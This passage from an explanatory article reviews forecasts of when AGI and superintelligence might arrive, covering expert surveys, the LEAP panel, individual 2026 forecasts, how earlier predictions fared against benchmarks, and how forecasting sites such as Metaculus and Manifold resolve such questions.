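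A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Some participants named the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the chance at fixed times, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, and their answers implied that the 50% point was 34 years away.

The same people's forecasts can also change a good deal in three years. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that included some participants from 2016. Their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

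### The few questions about superintelligence

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans across all professions after machines could do every task. The median answers were 10% within two years of that point and 60% within 30 years. In 2016, they were 10% and 50%.

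Suppose a researcher accepts both typical answers from 2023, a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and a 60% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that milestone. That researcher should give superintelligence at least a 30% chance by 2077 (0.5 × 0.6). Starting from the occupation question instead moves the date to 2146.

Participants also judged the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median participant gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as still divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when one might happen.

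### The forecasting panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes in the results are more likely to reflect changed opinions than different respondents.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. This standard is much higher than a typical person's performance but lower than most definitions of ASI.

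The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. With the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century included, the experts' probability is 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The 2050 date was 24 years away when the experts gave it, as was the 2047 date in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasters have tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, and leaves open whether the recent shift to earlier dates reflects new evidence or the same habit. The two surveys had different questions and participants, so the match may be a coincidence, but if it reflects this habit, the dates contain very little information about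 AI.

The panel also forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040. On average, the experts gave an 11% chance that its impact would be comparable to the rise of humans, the top level on the scale they used. An ASI might well have that much impact, but the scale measures AI's effects rather than its ability.

### Individual forecasts in late 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, mainly because of its rapid progress in mathematics.

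Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave two forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month. The Free Press Journal reported an estimate from Demis Hassabis in October, and Digg reported one from Shane Legg in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the views of the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario.

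| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | About ASI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | No |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years | No |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Borderline |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Not necessarily |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | On lower definitions |
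| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | On lower definitions |

None of these forecasts concerns Google DeepMind's main bar for ASI. Legg and Erdil may agree more than their dates suggest, because someone could consistently expect Legg's "Minimal AGI" in 2027 and full automation in 2040. Erdil and the AI Futures Project do seem to disagree. Both forecast similar events in which AI becomes better than any expert, but the AI Futures Project gives much higher odds for an earlier deadline.

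The AI Futures Project's forecast had recently changed a lot. Less than three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported that the group's timelines were only slightly shorter than before. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

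They call METR's report the biggest single reason for their new forecast. However, METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were between 1.3 and 3 times. The case for an intelligence explosion in 2027 would be much weaker at 1.3 and stronger at 3.

Other forecasters have changed direction too. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, forecasters generally shortened their AGI timelines in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025 and shortened them again in early 2026. Changing a forecast in response to news is reasonable, but these reversals suggest that a date given in any one month may soon be revised.

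### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Todd (2026) scored predictions from several groups, along with Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table combines some of those results with forecasts from LEAP.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd on FrontierMath, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
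| Todd on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP experts on METR's 80% time horizon, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Superforecasters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July |
| AI researchers on a famous unsolved maths problem, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

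All these forecasts underestimated the pace of progress or seemed likely to. METR published the 3.1-hour result before the LEAP survey had closed, with more than seven months of the forecast period left. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

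The mathematics forecasts also show that a question's rules can affect the answer. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some sceptics doubted that AI could have the necessary new ideas, and the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is strong evidence against this view. Others gave low odds because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. The proof doesn't refute this second reason, which concerns the timing of the award rather than AI's ability.

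Scientific American pointed out that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem as written, though many experts had imagined a version with no outside force. A proof without the force followed in November, so the difference mattered only briefly in this case.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, has done better than most forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. Revenue, however, has grown faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Any overall rating of *AI 2027* therefore depends on how much weight each measure gets.

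The errors ran the other way in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a record of prominent public predictions. Only one of the five that had come due by September 2026 was right, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four events didn't happen on time:

- AI would make radiologists obsolete.
- AI would write 90% of code in 2025.
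- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Five predictions are a small sample, and the Ledger collects the loudest ones, which are likely to be extreme. Todd's list is also selective, and Todd argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Still, the two records are fairly consistent. Forecasters mostly underestimated test scores, mathematics and revenue, while some famous people expected AI to change particular jobs too soon. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on employment or total economic output by now.

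Elon Musk's prediction about AI smarter than any human is the closest of these to a dated forecast of ASI. One failed prediction is some evidence about Musk's judgment but very little evidence about when ASI will arrive.

### From benchmarks to superintelligence

The benchmark record is some evidence that ASI will also come sooner than forecasters expect, because faster progress on difficult work makes most routes to ASI look shorter. But the misses in the table are not independent. Todd explains that progress sped up after 2024 and it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would continue. A forecaster who expected the old pace to return would have underestimated mathematics, programming and revenue all at once, so several misses may amount to little more than one mistake.

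A good record on benchmarks would also be weak evidence that someone could forecast ASI. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises two conditions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out in 2009 for trusting expert intuition. The subject must have regular patterns that people can learn, and the expert must have practised for a long time with feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day can compare hundreds of forecasts a year with what happened.

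People who forecast benchmark scores get some feedback every few months, when new models come out. The only feedback on forecasts of ASI's arrival is that a few early predicted dates have passed without it. Technologies may follow regular patterns as they go from expert level to far beyond it, but no technology has yet gone that far across virtually all tasks, so forecasters have had no cases to practise on.

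Forecasting skill in one area may not carry over even to a neighbouring one. Superforecasters have the best record on geopolitical questions, yet they were among the slowest on AI. AI forecasting systems raise the same problem, and Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers need to learn how much less accurate these systems become on questions unlike the usual ones. Questions about ASI are very different from those on which either superforecasters or AI systems have shown skill.

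Genewein and colleagues add that when growth is exponential or faster, small uncertainties grow quickly, so a median date may not help much with decisions. The range can be more useful. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. Someone planning for AGI would have to allow for both dates, and the range for ASI should be at least as wide.

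### How forecasting sites settle the question

A forecast of ASI needs a rule for deciding whether it came true. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict the gap between a "weak AGI" and the first superintelligent AI. Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) shows a median of 29.9 months from 320 forecasters. They gave a 25% chance to a gap of about eight months or less and 25% to one of more than ten years. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), a related question about a superintelligent "oracle", had a median of 19.1 months.

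Metaculus users expect superintelligence to follow their starting milestone much sooner than did the researchers in Grace and colleagues' surveys, who typically gave it only a 10% chance within two years of theirs. The researchers also started from a much higher milestone. Metaculus users count from the arrival of a weak AGI, which has to pass a Turing test (posing as a human in conversation) and three narrow tasks but could still be bad at most jobs.

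Metaculus has a stricter AGI question, and Longterm Wiki reproduces part of its rules. The system must have general robotic abilities and pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test if Metaculus's administrators consider the demonstration well designed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds the rules too strict because a system that could do any remote job might fail for lack of a robot body, and too loose because a system that passed might still be unable to manage a long project or make a scientific discovery.

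Users of the prediction market Manifold can bet on whether the site will declare superintelligence within six months of declaring AGI. Manifold bases both declarations on its users' opinions. For AGI, it holds a monthly poll on whether a weak version exists. It doesn't define AGI for the poll, except to say that a weak system needn't be able to handle physical objects. When the market opened, a third of respondents thought that weak AGI already existed.

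The market's creator prefers a poll because other markets depend on arbitrary criteria that one person chose. A poll would probably be good enough if an ASI were obviously superhuman at everything. In a less obvious case, the result could change because people started using the word "superintelligence" differently. President Trump's order to call all AI "Super Intelligence" might sway some voters even if the machines stayed the same. Bettors are therefore predicting what Manifold users will call superintelligence, which may not match any of the usual definitions.

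LEAP's AGI question has a detailed definition, but it too depends on a vote, because most panellists have to agree that AGI exists. Questions about future votes are easy to misread. A forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to say that AGI exists isn't necessarily giving AGI a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found a similar error.

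Long deadlines weaken the incentive to forecast carefully. Metaculus's question about superintelligent AI stays open until 2150, and its question about an oracle until 2200. Users who think superintelligence is centuries away won't live to get credit for being right, though those who expect it soon may. Scores also give little incentive to users who expect an ASI to kill everyone, since they don't expect to be alive to receive them.

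A forecasting site could avoid relying on votes by listing open problems with checkable answers and asking when a single system will have solved most of them. But a system could solve them without being superintelligent, so forecasters would be predicting success on those problems rather than the arrival of superintelligence.
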